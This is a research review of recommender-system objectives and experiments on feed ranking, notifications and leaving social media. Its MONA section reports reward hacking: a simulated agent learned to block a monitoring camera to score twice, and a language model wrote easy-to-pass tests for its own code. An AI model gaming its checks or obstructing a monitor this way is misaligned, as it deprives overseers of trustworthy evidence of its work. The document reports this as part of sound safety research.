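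The method also requires a model of how preferences would have developed otherwise. Engineers generally can't get one from experiments when effects unfold over several steps, so they have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. Somebody must make the ethical choice of what counts as delicate.

A penalty on preference shifts, like the one Carroll's team tested in 2022, lowers the system's score for moving people away from the preferences they started with or would naturally have developed. Suppose the user wouldn't have changed without B, and let w be the total weight on the two extra scores. Once B has changed the user, showing more of it scores 0.8 + 0.3w a day, compared with 0.5 + 0.5w for A. A system with a long enough horizon still chooses B if w is below 1.5. With the team's equal weights, w is 2 and the system chooses A. The penalty applies equally to a hobby and a compulsion,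 so a weight high enough to prevent one also prevents the other.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight possible objectives for systems whose users can change, and found that each either left room for unwanted influence or was too cautious. For instance, serving only a person's initial preferences can lock in views the person would have outgrown. One of their own proposals allows a policy only if every version of the person, before and after any change, rates it at least as highly as having no system. Suppose the user would see A without the system, and clicks stand for preferences. A person who has not yet tried B rates B at 0.3 a day and A at 0.5, so the rule would reject the bass lesson as well as the gambling clips. In several of the paper's examples, the only policy the rule permits is to do nothing.

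To treat the two differently, somebody has to judge which change is good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, put that judgement into the reward. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system maximises only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in the future. If a reviewer adds 0.3 for the bass lesson and nothing for the gambling clip, the lesson scores 0.6 and beats A's 0.5, while the clip stays at 0.3. The foresight comes from the reviewer, so the system has no incentive to discover long-term strategies that the reviewer wouldn't endorse.

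None of the MONA experiments involved a feed. In one, a simulated agent had to push a single block into a hole, monitored by a camera. When trained with a long horizon, it learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then score twice. When trained with a one-step horizon and approval, it pushed in one block as intended. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary RL, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, it earned less training reward, but its programs did better on independent tests.

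A system trained with MONA misses good strategies that the overseer can't foresee, and the method doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step, such as a misleading headline that gets an immediate click. The system can also be rewarded for content that the reviewer overrates. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for systems of early 2025, and advised closer monitoring first.

A large feed would also need a model to imitate the reviewers, since people can't assess every post for every user. One way to train it is on what users did later, as Pinterest does when it predicts saves and downloads in the rest of a session. But a supervised model that predicted clicks over the next 30 days would score A at 15 and B at 23.5, which would restore the incentive to change the user even without RL. Farquhar's team found the same weakness in an experiment where approval came from simulating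 the outcome, and the system again learned to exploit the reward over several steps. How far approval can depend on outcomes before the protection fails is still an open question, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returns to the camera experiment to study it.

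## Engagement-ranked feeds compared with chronological ones

Researchers studying a real feed have to ask users what they prefer or infer it from their behavior. Several teams have compared feeds ranked by predicted engagement with feeds in another order, usually chronological, which puts the newest posts from followed accounts first. These experiments test engagement ranking as a whole. None compares a click predictor with a long-horizon RL system, so they can't show whether planning ahead would make a feed better or worse for its users.

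### What Twitter's ranking promoted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter's feed with 806 US users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the team separately fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed.

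Participants then rated all the posts in random order. For each post, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If the post was political, they also judged whether it was hostile to their political opponents and said how it made them feel about each side.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average post in the ranked feed expressed more anger than about 68% of posts in the chronological one.

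| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
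| Reader wants such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. People slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but for political posts they preferred the chronological selection. Ranking also increased anger most in political posts.

The chronological feed already reflects whom people chose to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the extra anger. But people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and authors learn to write posts that rank well. The ranking therefore also influences the chronological feed, so the comparison may understate its full effect. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's US users as a whole.

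### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli's team then used the answers to build a third feed. They scored the roughly 20 posts shown to each person as 1 if the person wanted such posts, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want them, and kept the ten with the highest scores. Posts in this feed expressed less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in Twitter's ranking, and the feed made readers happier.

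The new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer posts by the reader's political opponents. It showed fewer posts attacking the reader's own side, but about as many attacking the other side. It did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

The team avoided this side effect with a small change to how it ranked the many posts with equal scores. It had originally ordered them at random. When it instead put posts without hostility towards opponents first, such hostility fell sharply and people saw no more posts from their own side than before. The team had only 20 posts to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so the result is weak evidence of what a platform could achieve with thousands of candidates.

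### Longer sessions that are worth less

People may respond to posts they say they don't want because they find them hard to resist. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

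In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user looks at one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. The expected number of items in a session, T, and the session's net value to the reflective self, S, are

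T = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

S = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first part of each equation covers the items up to the point where the reflective self has had enough. The second part covers the items the user then consumes on impulse, which add no value and subtract W each. If S would be negative, the user doesn't open the app. The table uses invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net value |
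|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Hardest to put down | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen the session from 10 items to 14. One makes the user better off and the other worse off, but an A/B test of session length would give the same result for both. A platform could therefore harm its users while trying to please them. If it kept making its content harder to put down, sessions would grow until p reached about 0.91, and then the user would abruptly stop visiting.

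Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness", and it isn't always bad. Suppose items become more enjoyable as they become more moreish, so that v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1. The user is then best off at p = 0.68, with sessions of about 12 items. Sessions are longest at p = 0.95, at about 30 items, but they have no net value for the user.

A longer horizon wouldn't solve this problem by itself. The user in the model keeps coming back as long as S isn't negative, so a system that maximised total engagement over many visits would stop just short of driving the user away. It would avoid the last row of the table but still rank the fourth row above the second.

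The model assumes that people correctly predict how long they will get stuck, and it leaves out habits that build up across sessions. It also treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a value judgement that data cannot settle.

### Can people say what they want?

Economists have usually trusted what people do over what they say. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may predict behaviour poorly, and that participants may give the answers they think researchers want to hear. For example, someone who enjoys political fights may not like to admit it. Judging 20 posts in a row is also tiring and unlike scrolling through a feed, although the team excluded people who failed attention checks.

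The feed built from stated preferences gives some reason to doubt that people were merely trying to look good. If they had been, they would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents as well as on their own side, and they didn't. Platforms have also found stated preferences useful. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in ranking can improve retention.

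Some kinds of engagement also fit people's stated values better than others. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) asked 715 US users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts from accounts they followed. A correlation of 1 would mean that a person's ranking of the values matched their ranking in the posts exactly, and −1 that it was the reverse.

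On average, people's values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in the posts available from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For the posts they replied to, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats.

People may often reply to a post because they object to it, but X's ranking gives predicted replies a large weight and counts them as a sign of interest. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this could create a loop in which people who argue with posts are shown more posts to argue with. They didn't test the loop directly, and their evidence on replies is limited. Of the 961 likes, reposts and replies they recorded from 149 people, only about 65 were replies.

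### Chronological feeds during the 2020 election

Researchers can use an audit to find what a ranking promotes, but not how months of using it affect people. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to test these effects during the 2020 US election. They randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to either a chronological feed or the usual ranking for three months.

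People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms, and they liked, commented and reshared less. They spent some of the freed time on competing platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that they spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, or about 2.2 and 5.6 extra hours over the study.

Munger, who writes the blog *Never Met a Science*, took the fall in time spent as proof that a chronological feed is a worse experience. He may be right, since people who went to TikTok evidently wanted something the chronological feed lacked. But in Kleinberg's model, sessions also get shorter when a feed becomes easier to put down, which makes the user better off.

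In Facebook's chronological feed, the share of uncivil content fell by almost half, which fits the hostility that Milli's team found in Twitter's ranking. But the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and people saw more political content. The share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%.

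Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political attitudes. People with chronological feeds were no less polarised over issues and disliked the other party just as much. They knew roughly as much about the election and were as likely to vote.

A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, had a similar outcome. Reducing content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes.

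Three months may be too short to change political views, especially during a presidential campaign. The participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends posted and shared. An experiment on individual users can't measure how a platform-wide change would affect both authors and readers. Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the collaboration, judged the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

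### Switching the ranking on

Guess and colleagues took a ranked feed away from people who may have had it for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested adding one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment turned ranking on for some people and off for others.

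Among people who started with the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 25% regarded the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on political views.

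The ranked feed contained 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts than the chronological one. It also had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched the ranking on began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues argue that those who switch it off keep following such accounts, so their feeds, and therefore their views, change less.

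They suggest that this helps explain why the Meta study found no effect. It can't be the whole explanation, because switching the ranking on also didn't change dislike of the other party, one of the Meta study's main measures. The people who had chosen a chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways that made them respond more strongly. The political direction of the effect is specific to X in 2023, but the way it persisted could matter elsewhere, because removing a ranking won't undo its influence if it has already changed whom people follow.

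### Re-ranking the feed to reduce hostility

Chronological order is only one alternative, and researchers have since tested feeds designed to reduce hostility. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in X's ranked feed. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports a sample of 1,256 US users in the summer of 2024. After ten days, people's feelings towards the other party had changed by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Moving hostile posts down didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

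A much longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found a similar effect. It randomly assigned 9,386 Facebook, X and Reddit users to keep their usual feeds or use one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some alternatives moved constructive posts up, while others added news or posts that defied political stereotypes.

Across all five feeds, the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. In the United States, that gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades. The team's combined index of polarisation fell by only 0.027 standard deviations, which was significant at the 5% level. The index was one of ten main outcomes, and if none of ten independent outcomes had changed, there would be a 40% chance of at least one reaching that level. However,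 the effect was in the same direction for all five feeds, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. The rise suggests that X's ranking wasn't maximizing the time these users spent there. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

Overall, people reported slightly worse experiences with the alternative feeds, mostly because of the two that added news or stereotype-defying posts. The feed that moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant decline in people's experience.

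*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, a 2026 study led by William Brady, randomly assigned 2,000 partisan Americans to one of three feeds on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, for eight weeks around the same election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and the third gave less weight to politically extreme users. Northwestern University (2026) reported that engagement ranking amplified toxic and moralised political posts and increased outrage, while the third feed reduced that amplification without making the platform less enjoyable. Together with Stray's results, this suggests that people mind losing hostile posts less than they mind getting political posts they didn't ask for.

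## What happens when notifications are delayed or switched off

Unlike a feed, a notification can arrive during a meal, a lecture or a conversation. In experiments lasting from a day to two weeks, researchers have silenced or delayed people's notifications to find out the effects of these interruptions. The experiments covered notifications from all kinds of apps, including friends' messages that no ranking system had chosen.

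### Annoyance, fatigue and burnout

*Annoyance* is brief irritation at a particular notification, such as one that wakes someone up. *Social media fatigue* is a more lasting weariness, usually from having too much to read and answer, that makes a person want to withdraw from social media. *Burnout* is more serious. The World Health Organization defines it as the result of chronic workplace stress, with exhaustion, cynicism about the job and reduced effectiveness. Someone can find an app's notifications annoying for years without developing fatigue or burnout.

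The experiments described here mostly measured attention, stress, anxiety and how productive people felt. None measured burnout or social media fatigue. The evidence on annoyance comes from interviews and surveys in which people explain why they turned notifications off.

### A week or a day without alerts

In *Silence Your Phones* (2016), Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn asked 221 students at a Canadian university to spend one week with alerts on and their phones within reach, and another with alerts off and their phones out of sight. About half did the two weeks in the opposite order. After each week, the students rated how often they had experienced 18 symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), from 1 (never) to 4 (often). The team recruited ordinary students rather than people diagnosed with ADHD.

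Inattention averaged 2.38 with alerts on and 2.27 with alerts off, and hyperactivity fell from 2.11 with alerts on to 2.01 with them off. Each difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, though the paper calls the effects medium-sized. Students felt about as interrupted in the week with alerts on as they normally did, so the comparison shows roughly what they would gain by switching alerts off.

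Switching alerts off had no direct effect on productivity or wellbeing. Students whose attention suffered more with alerts on also felt less productive and less connected to others that week, but a stressful week could have caused all three. The students knew when their alerts were on and may have given the answers they thought they should. Keeping the phone out of sight could also have helped by itself, since it removes a temptation to check.

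*Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (Pielot and Rello, 2017) describes a 2015 experiment in which 30 volunteers kept their phones but turned off alerts on all their devices for one working day, and left alerts on for another. The table shows how strongly they agreed with five statements, from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree).

| Statement | Alerts on | Alerts off |
|---|---|---|
| I felt distracted | 2.6 | 1.9 |
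| I felt productive | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| I felt worried about missing notifications | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| I felt connected with my social group | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| I felt stressed | 2.0 | 2.0 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The worry had some basis, because eight of the 30 said they had missed something important or urgent. One missed a group chat about meeting to sign a birthday card, and another's friend got angry at not getting a reply. Twelve said they had checked their devices more often than usual. Pielot and Rello suggest that stress didn't change because relief from interruptions and fear of missing something cancelled each other out.

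The researchers had planned to silence notifications for a week, but so many people refused that the researchers shortened the period to one day. The volunteers therefore had little time to get used to the silence or to warn everyone who expected quick replies.

### Three batches a day

In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues tested whether people could have fewer interruptions without worrying more. They recruited smartphone owners in India and installed an app that controlled when notifications appeared. After a normal week, they randomly assigned each person to one of four schedules for two weeks: notifications as usual, hourly batches, three batches a day (at 9:00, 15:00 and 21:00), or no notifications. Everyone could still open apps to check for new messages. The analysis covers the 237 people who completed at least three-quarters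 of the daily surveys.

| Average | As usual | Hourly | Three a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention (1–5) | 2.52 | 2.40 | 2.08* | 2.59 |
| Felt stressed (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42* | 2.94 |
| Felt productive (1–7) | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94* | 4.50 |
| Felt anxious (1–7) | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17* |
| Felt they were missing important notifications (1–7) | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62* | 3.47* |
| Phone unlocks | 57.3 | 50.0 | 37.2* | 46.0 |

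An asterisk marks a significant difference from usual delivery at the 5% level. People who got three batches a day were more attentive and less stressed, felt more productive, and unlocked their phones about a third less often. Those who got hourly batches felt less interrupted, but nothing else changed significantly. Those who got no notifications also felt less interrupted, but were more anxious and no more attentive than people with usual delivery.

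The team compared the four groups on 28 measures without adjusting for the number of tests. Twelve measures differed at the 5% level, compared with the one or two expected by chance, although several of the measures overlap. Batching had no detectable effect on depression, enjoyment of work or the feeling of using the phone too much. When asked several weeks later, participants didn't seem to have noticed the benefits, which makes it less likely that they had reported what they expected to feel.

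### Why batches may help when silence doesn't

Batching notifications reduces the number of interruptions. *Dismissed!* (Pielot, Vradi and Park, 2018) recorded a median of 56 notifications a day among 278 phone users. Spread evenly over 16 waking hours, that is one every 17 minutes. Hourly batches would cut the 56 interruptions to 16, with an average wait of half an hour. Delivering three batches a day instead would raise the average daytime wait to about three hours.

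Hourly batches barely helped, though they should have brought most of the benefit if the number of interruptions were all that mattered. The hourly group fell between the usual group and the three-batch group on attention, stress, productivity and unlocks, so it may have had real benefits that were too small to detect with about 60 people in each group. An hour may also be too short to settle into demanding work.

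Each interruption seems brief. *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which a notification disrupted concentration for about seven seconds. At that rate, 56 notifications a day would disrupt it for about six and a half minutes. Any further disruption would have to come from reading and replying, drifting into other apps, or waiting for the next message. The same study found that the number of notifications and the frequency of checking predicted the disruption better than total screen time did.

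The predictable timing of notifications may matter more than their number. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, a short account of the experiment, credits the fixed schedule. When messages arrive at unpredictable times, checking the phone brings occasional, unpredictable rewards, which are particularly good at sustaining a habit. Someone who knows that the next batch will arrive at three o'clock has less reason to check the phone before then.

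Someone who gets no notifications has no scheduled delivery to wait for. An empty lock screen no longer means that nobody has written, so they have to open each app to find out, and an hour later they wonder again. Fitz and colleagues found that greater fear of missing out in the group without notifications could statistically account for its extra anxiety.

However, the people who got three batches a day felt slightly more strongly than the silent group that they were missing important notifications, but their anxiety didn't rise significantly. Fear of missing out therefore doesn't seem to be enough on its own to raise anxiety. Knowing when the next batch will arrive may keep that fear from becoming anxiety, but the experiment didn't test this. The app also prevented people from changing the setting, and Fitz and colleagues suspect that this loss of control made the silence more stressful.

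### No drop in screen time

*Beyond the Buzz* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 205 people that tested whether turning off notifications reduces screen time, as it should if notifications are what keep people on their phones. Participants' phones recorded how often and how long they were used. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which guards against picking out favourable results afterwards.

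A week without notifications didn't change screen time or how often people checked their phones. It also had no effect on distraction, productivity, feelings of control or the sense of using the phone too much. Fear of missing out rose, and the only improvement was that checking felt less like a habit. People in Fitz's silent group had also been more likely to say they checked their phones for specific reasons.

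The trial is larger and much longer than Pielot and Rello's one-day study, so its results on distraction and productivity deserve more weight. Volunteers in the shorter study may have enjoyed a novelty that wore off, or worked harder because they were taking part in a challenge.

The result on screen time is compatible with an earlier study, cited by Pielot and Rello, in which 79% of phone sessions followed a notification. Someone who gets a notification every 17 minutes will often have received one shortly before picking up the phone for another reason, so the 79% figure doesn't measure how many sessions would disappear without notifications.

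Platforms have found in their own tests that notifications bring people back. The effects are usually well under 1%, too small for a trial with 205 people to detect. Total screen time can also stay the same while people switch from one app to another, which still matters to the company whose app loses the visit.

The rise in fear of missing out is better supported because it appeared in both randomised trials. *The relationship between fear of missing out, digital technology use, and psychological well-being*, a review, found that most studies of the subject were correlational and only four used experiments. Correlational studies make it hard to tell whether heavy phone use causes the fear or results from it.

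### How many people turn notifications off

The best recent survey data are about news alerts. *Walking the notification tightrope* (2025), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual *Digital News Report*, covers eight countries, including the United States, Germany, India and Kenya. 79% of respondents got no news alerts in an average week. Of these, 43% (about 34% of all respondents) said they had disabled them.

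That figure overstates how many people tried alerts and gave up on them. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast*, Nic Newman, the report's lead author, explained that "disabled" includes people who refused alerts when they installed the app. Newman's *Walking the mobile notification tightrope* includes a breakdown that lets readers separate the reasons.

| Reason | Share of people without alerts | Share of all respondents (calculated) |
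|---|---|---|
| Too many alerts | 19% | 15% |
| Disabled when downloading the app | 15% | 12% |
| Alerts not useful enough | 10% | 8% |

About a third of these people had therefore said no before the app sent them anything, so they can't have been reacting to its alerts. They may have been reacting to alerts from other apps.

Some people gave reasons largely unrelated to the number or relevance of alerts. One American turned off all news apps after Donald Trump's election, and another respondent found the alerts distressing. Others complained about misleading headlines, or about alerts for articles they had to pay to read.

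People may disable notifications from social media apps at quite different rates from news alerts. Platforms know their own rates but seldom publish them.

*About half of Americans say they spend too much time on their smartphone* (Bishop, Sidoti and Anderson, 2026) reports a newer survey about phone use more generally, in which the Pew Research Center questioned 9,750 US adults in May and June. It found that 53% thought they spent too much time on their phones, and 45% had tried to cut back in the past year. Only a quarter of those who tried said they had been very or extremely successful. These figures suggest that many people want to use their phones less, but not that they blame notifications. Judging by *Beyond the Buzz*, turning notifications off wouldn't be a reliable way to cut back.

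### When the only choice is all or nothing

People sometimes disable notifications they would like to keep because they have no other way to stop the rest. Suppose Leila gets 20 notifications a day from one app. Four are messages from friends, each worth 3 points to her, and 16 are recommended posts, each of which costs her 1 point in annoyance. Her options are then worth

keep everything: 4 × 3 − 16 × 1 = −4

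turn everything off: 0

keep only friends' messages: 4 × 3 = 12

If the app has a single switch, Leila turns everything off and loses four messages a day that she wanted. She still has a choice, but she can't refuse the recommendations without giving up the messages. If the app had sent only ten recommendations, keeping everything would have been worth 2 points and she would have left notifications on. With a separate switch for recommendations, she would have turned them off and kept the messages.

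In *The Implications of Mobile Notifications for User Experience of a Social Network Service*, Vihavainen and Väänänen-Vainio-Mattila (2013) studied 11 young Facebook users in Finland, first for about a month without notifications and then for another with Socially, an app that pushed news from Facebook to their phones. By default, the app sent updates every 30 minutes, with a sound and a vibration. Users could change the interval to one hour, four hours or a day, or choose "never". They couldn't limit updates to close friends or turn off the vibration.

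Three of the 11 participants kept the notifications throughout, and six stopped them within a week. The main complaint was a lack of control. Six of the 11 said Socially had led them to read Facebook more, but the researchers also found that notifications reduced people's interest in Facebook and that opening it themselves felt more meaningful. This is the closest any of these studies came to social media fatigue, but the evidence comes from interviews and questionnaires with only 11 people and no comparison group.

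The other two never used the notifications because the settings confused them. One had turned notifications off by accident, and the other didn't realise that the app had to stay open in the background.

Phones and apps now offer finer controls over notifications, but Pielot and Rello cite a study in which only about 10% of people used the more sophisticated options, such as different settings for different apps. When someone first uses an app, the request for permission to send notifications is usually a simple yes or no. The Reuters Institute recommends letting people vary the number and type of alerts they get, which would give someone who wants only breaking news a reason to say yes.

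Some people become more selective about notifications after a period without them. After Pielot and Rello's one-day experiment, 22 of the 30 volunteers planned to disable some notifications or silence their phones at certain times. Two years later, 13 had kept to their plans fully and four partly. One still allowed notifications for important text messages but none from Facebook or other social media. By contrast, all 20 office workers in a 2010 study turned their email alerts back on after a week without them. They valued knowing what had arrived, even though they found the alerts disruptive.

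Pielot and Rello compare the spread of notifications to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders each gain by adding cows to a shared pasture until no grass is left. An app gets all the extra visits from one more notification but suffers only part of the harm from annoying people. If people respond by silencing the whole phone or refusing permission to new apps, apps that send few notifications suffer too. A system that learns only from its own app's data can learn not to drive people to disable that app's notifications, but it can't learn to avoid harming other apps.

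### Do more notifications make people disable them?

People's stated reasons for turning notifications off are weak evidence of the cause. Many say they were getting too many, and they may well be right, but someone who is losing interest in an app may find even three notifications a day too many.

According to the Reuters Institute, The Times of London sends no more than four alerts a day because sending more can cause a spike in uninstalls of its app. The BBC sends up to ten, while The Jerusalem Post and CNN Indonesia typically send up to 50. Bad news could also explain a spike in uninstalls after a busy day, because publishers send more alerts when there is more bad news, and some people disable alerts to avoid it. The publishers that send up to 50 may also have readers who want more alerts.

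In all the silencing experiments, the researchers decided how notifications arrived and then measured how people felt. None counted how many people disabled notifications after receiving more of them, or less relevant ones, so the experiments can't settle whether such changes lead people to opt out. The platforms' own tests come closer. LinkedIn and Douyin both saw fewer people opt out under their new systems, but those systems changed the timing and choice of notifications as well as their number. Twitter found no significant effect on opt-outs when it sent more notifications.

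A platform could test directly whether volume or irrelevance drives people to switch off notifications. It could randomly assign people to receive 4 or 12 a day, choose the notifications by predicted relevance for half of each group and at random for the other half, and count opt-outs over several months. If volume drives opt-outs, they should be higher at 12 a day than at 4, however the notifications are chosen. If irrelevance is the cause, random selection should produce more opt-outs at either volume.

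The silencing experiments varied whether and when notifications arrived, but not the algorithm that selected them. Comparing click prediction with long-horizon RL would require an experiment in which each system chose the same number of notifications from the same candidates. Messaging apps are the largest source of phone notifications, so much of the anxiety people felt when these were silenced may have been about missing messages from friends and colleagues. Turning off only the recommendations that platforms choose could leave people calmer and less worried than silencing everything, but none of these experiments tried it.

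## What happens when people leave a platform

Many people who turn off an app's notifications keep using it, but some use it less and others leave. When someone leaves, it seems a clear sign that the platform has failed them. Kuaishou has trained a feed to bring people back sooner. Researchers have asked people whether they intend to quit, checked whether they do, and paid them to stay away for a while.

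### Fatigue and the intention to quit

In surveys, people who feel tired of social media are more likely to say that they will use it less or stop. *Social Media Fatigue and Discontinuous Usage* (Liu, Mohamad and Azlan, 2025) combined 107 studies with 57,865 participants. Fatigue and discontinuous usage had a correlation of 0.50 across the 75 studies that measured both. *A meta-analysis of social media fatigue*, which covers 64 studies, also reports a medium-to-large link.

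Liu's team counted cutting back, taking a break, switching platforms and quitting as a single outcome, so these correlations don't show how many people leave. The team noted that most users reduce their activity rather than quit.

Many of the surveys also measure intentions to quit, often in the same questionnaire as fatigue. Someone who has just had an argument on Facebook may report both exhaustion and a wish to quit, then open the app the next morning. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users feel exhausted, and 120 of them say they plan to quit, compared with 80 of the other 800. The correlation between exhaustion and planning to quit is 0.5, even if only five of the 1,000 ever leave.

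Some causes of fatigue may also keep people on a platform. In Liu's analysis, people with a greater fear of missing out were more fatigued, but they were less likely to cut back or quit than equally fatigued people with less of this fear.

### Records of departure

Tracking accounts over time would give better evidence, though researchers would have to decide what counts as leaving. A person can delete the app and keep using the website, or stop visiting without closing the account. The notification-volume experiment suggested in the previous section could show whether frequent notifications make people leave, if researchers also counted uninstalls and lapsed accounts.

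The tests at Twitter, LinkedIn and Douyin tracked opt-outs rather than departures, and the spikes in uninstalls at The Times of London may have had other causes. None of this shows how often frequent notifications make people leave.

### Four weeks without Facebook

Researchers can measure the effects of leaving a platform by paying randomly chosen people to leave. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked 2,743 US users for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate Facebook for four weeks around the 2018 midterm elections. A computer had already picked each person's offer. Anyone whose offer was higher than their minimum had to deactivate and received the full offer.

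This procedure gives people a reason to answer honestly. Someone who would accept $60 gains nothing by asking for $90. If the offer is $102, they get $102 either way, and if it is $75, they miss a deal they wanted.

The team then took the people who had asked for less than $102 to deactivate and compared those randomly offered $102 with those offered nothing. More than 90% of those paid to deactivate did so, according to regular checks of their profile pages.

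Deactivation freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People said they spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time on other social media. Their knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 standard deviations and their political polarisation by 0.16. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, about 25 to 40% of the effect of treatments such as self-help therapy, but their answers to daily text messages asking how they felt at that moment showed no significant improvement.

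About 80% of the people who deactivated said it had been good for them. Several weeks after the experiment, they reported using Facebook's mobile app 11 fewer minutes a day than the comparison group, a reduction of 22%. After nine weeks, 5% had still not reactivated their accounts. Some may have lost the habit, and others may have enjoyed life without Facebook more than they expected.

Most people came back, though, and they still valued Facebook highly. Before the experiment, the median user wanted $100 to give it up for four weeks. Four weeks away reduced the payment people wanted for another four weeks off by up to 14%. The comparison excluded everyone who had asked for $102 or more, and these people may have been the most attached to Facebook.

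### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, conducted before the 2020 presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The team randomly offered 27% of them $150 to deactivate for six weeks. The rest received $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so that everyone would feel they were in a deactivation study. The experiment therefore measured the effect of five additional weeks away.

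During those five weeks, people in the comparison groups used the platform on about 90% of days, compared with 15 to 20% for those paid to stay away. At the end, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Where the median user would move to | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |
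| Share of the average psychological treatment's effect (calculated) | 22% | 15% |

The average effect across happiness, depression and anxiety was equivalent to 3.8% of people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook result was statistically significant, but the Instagram result was not once the team adjusted for the 61 outcomes in the wider study.

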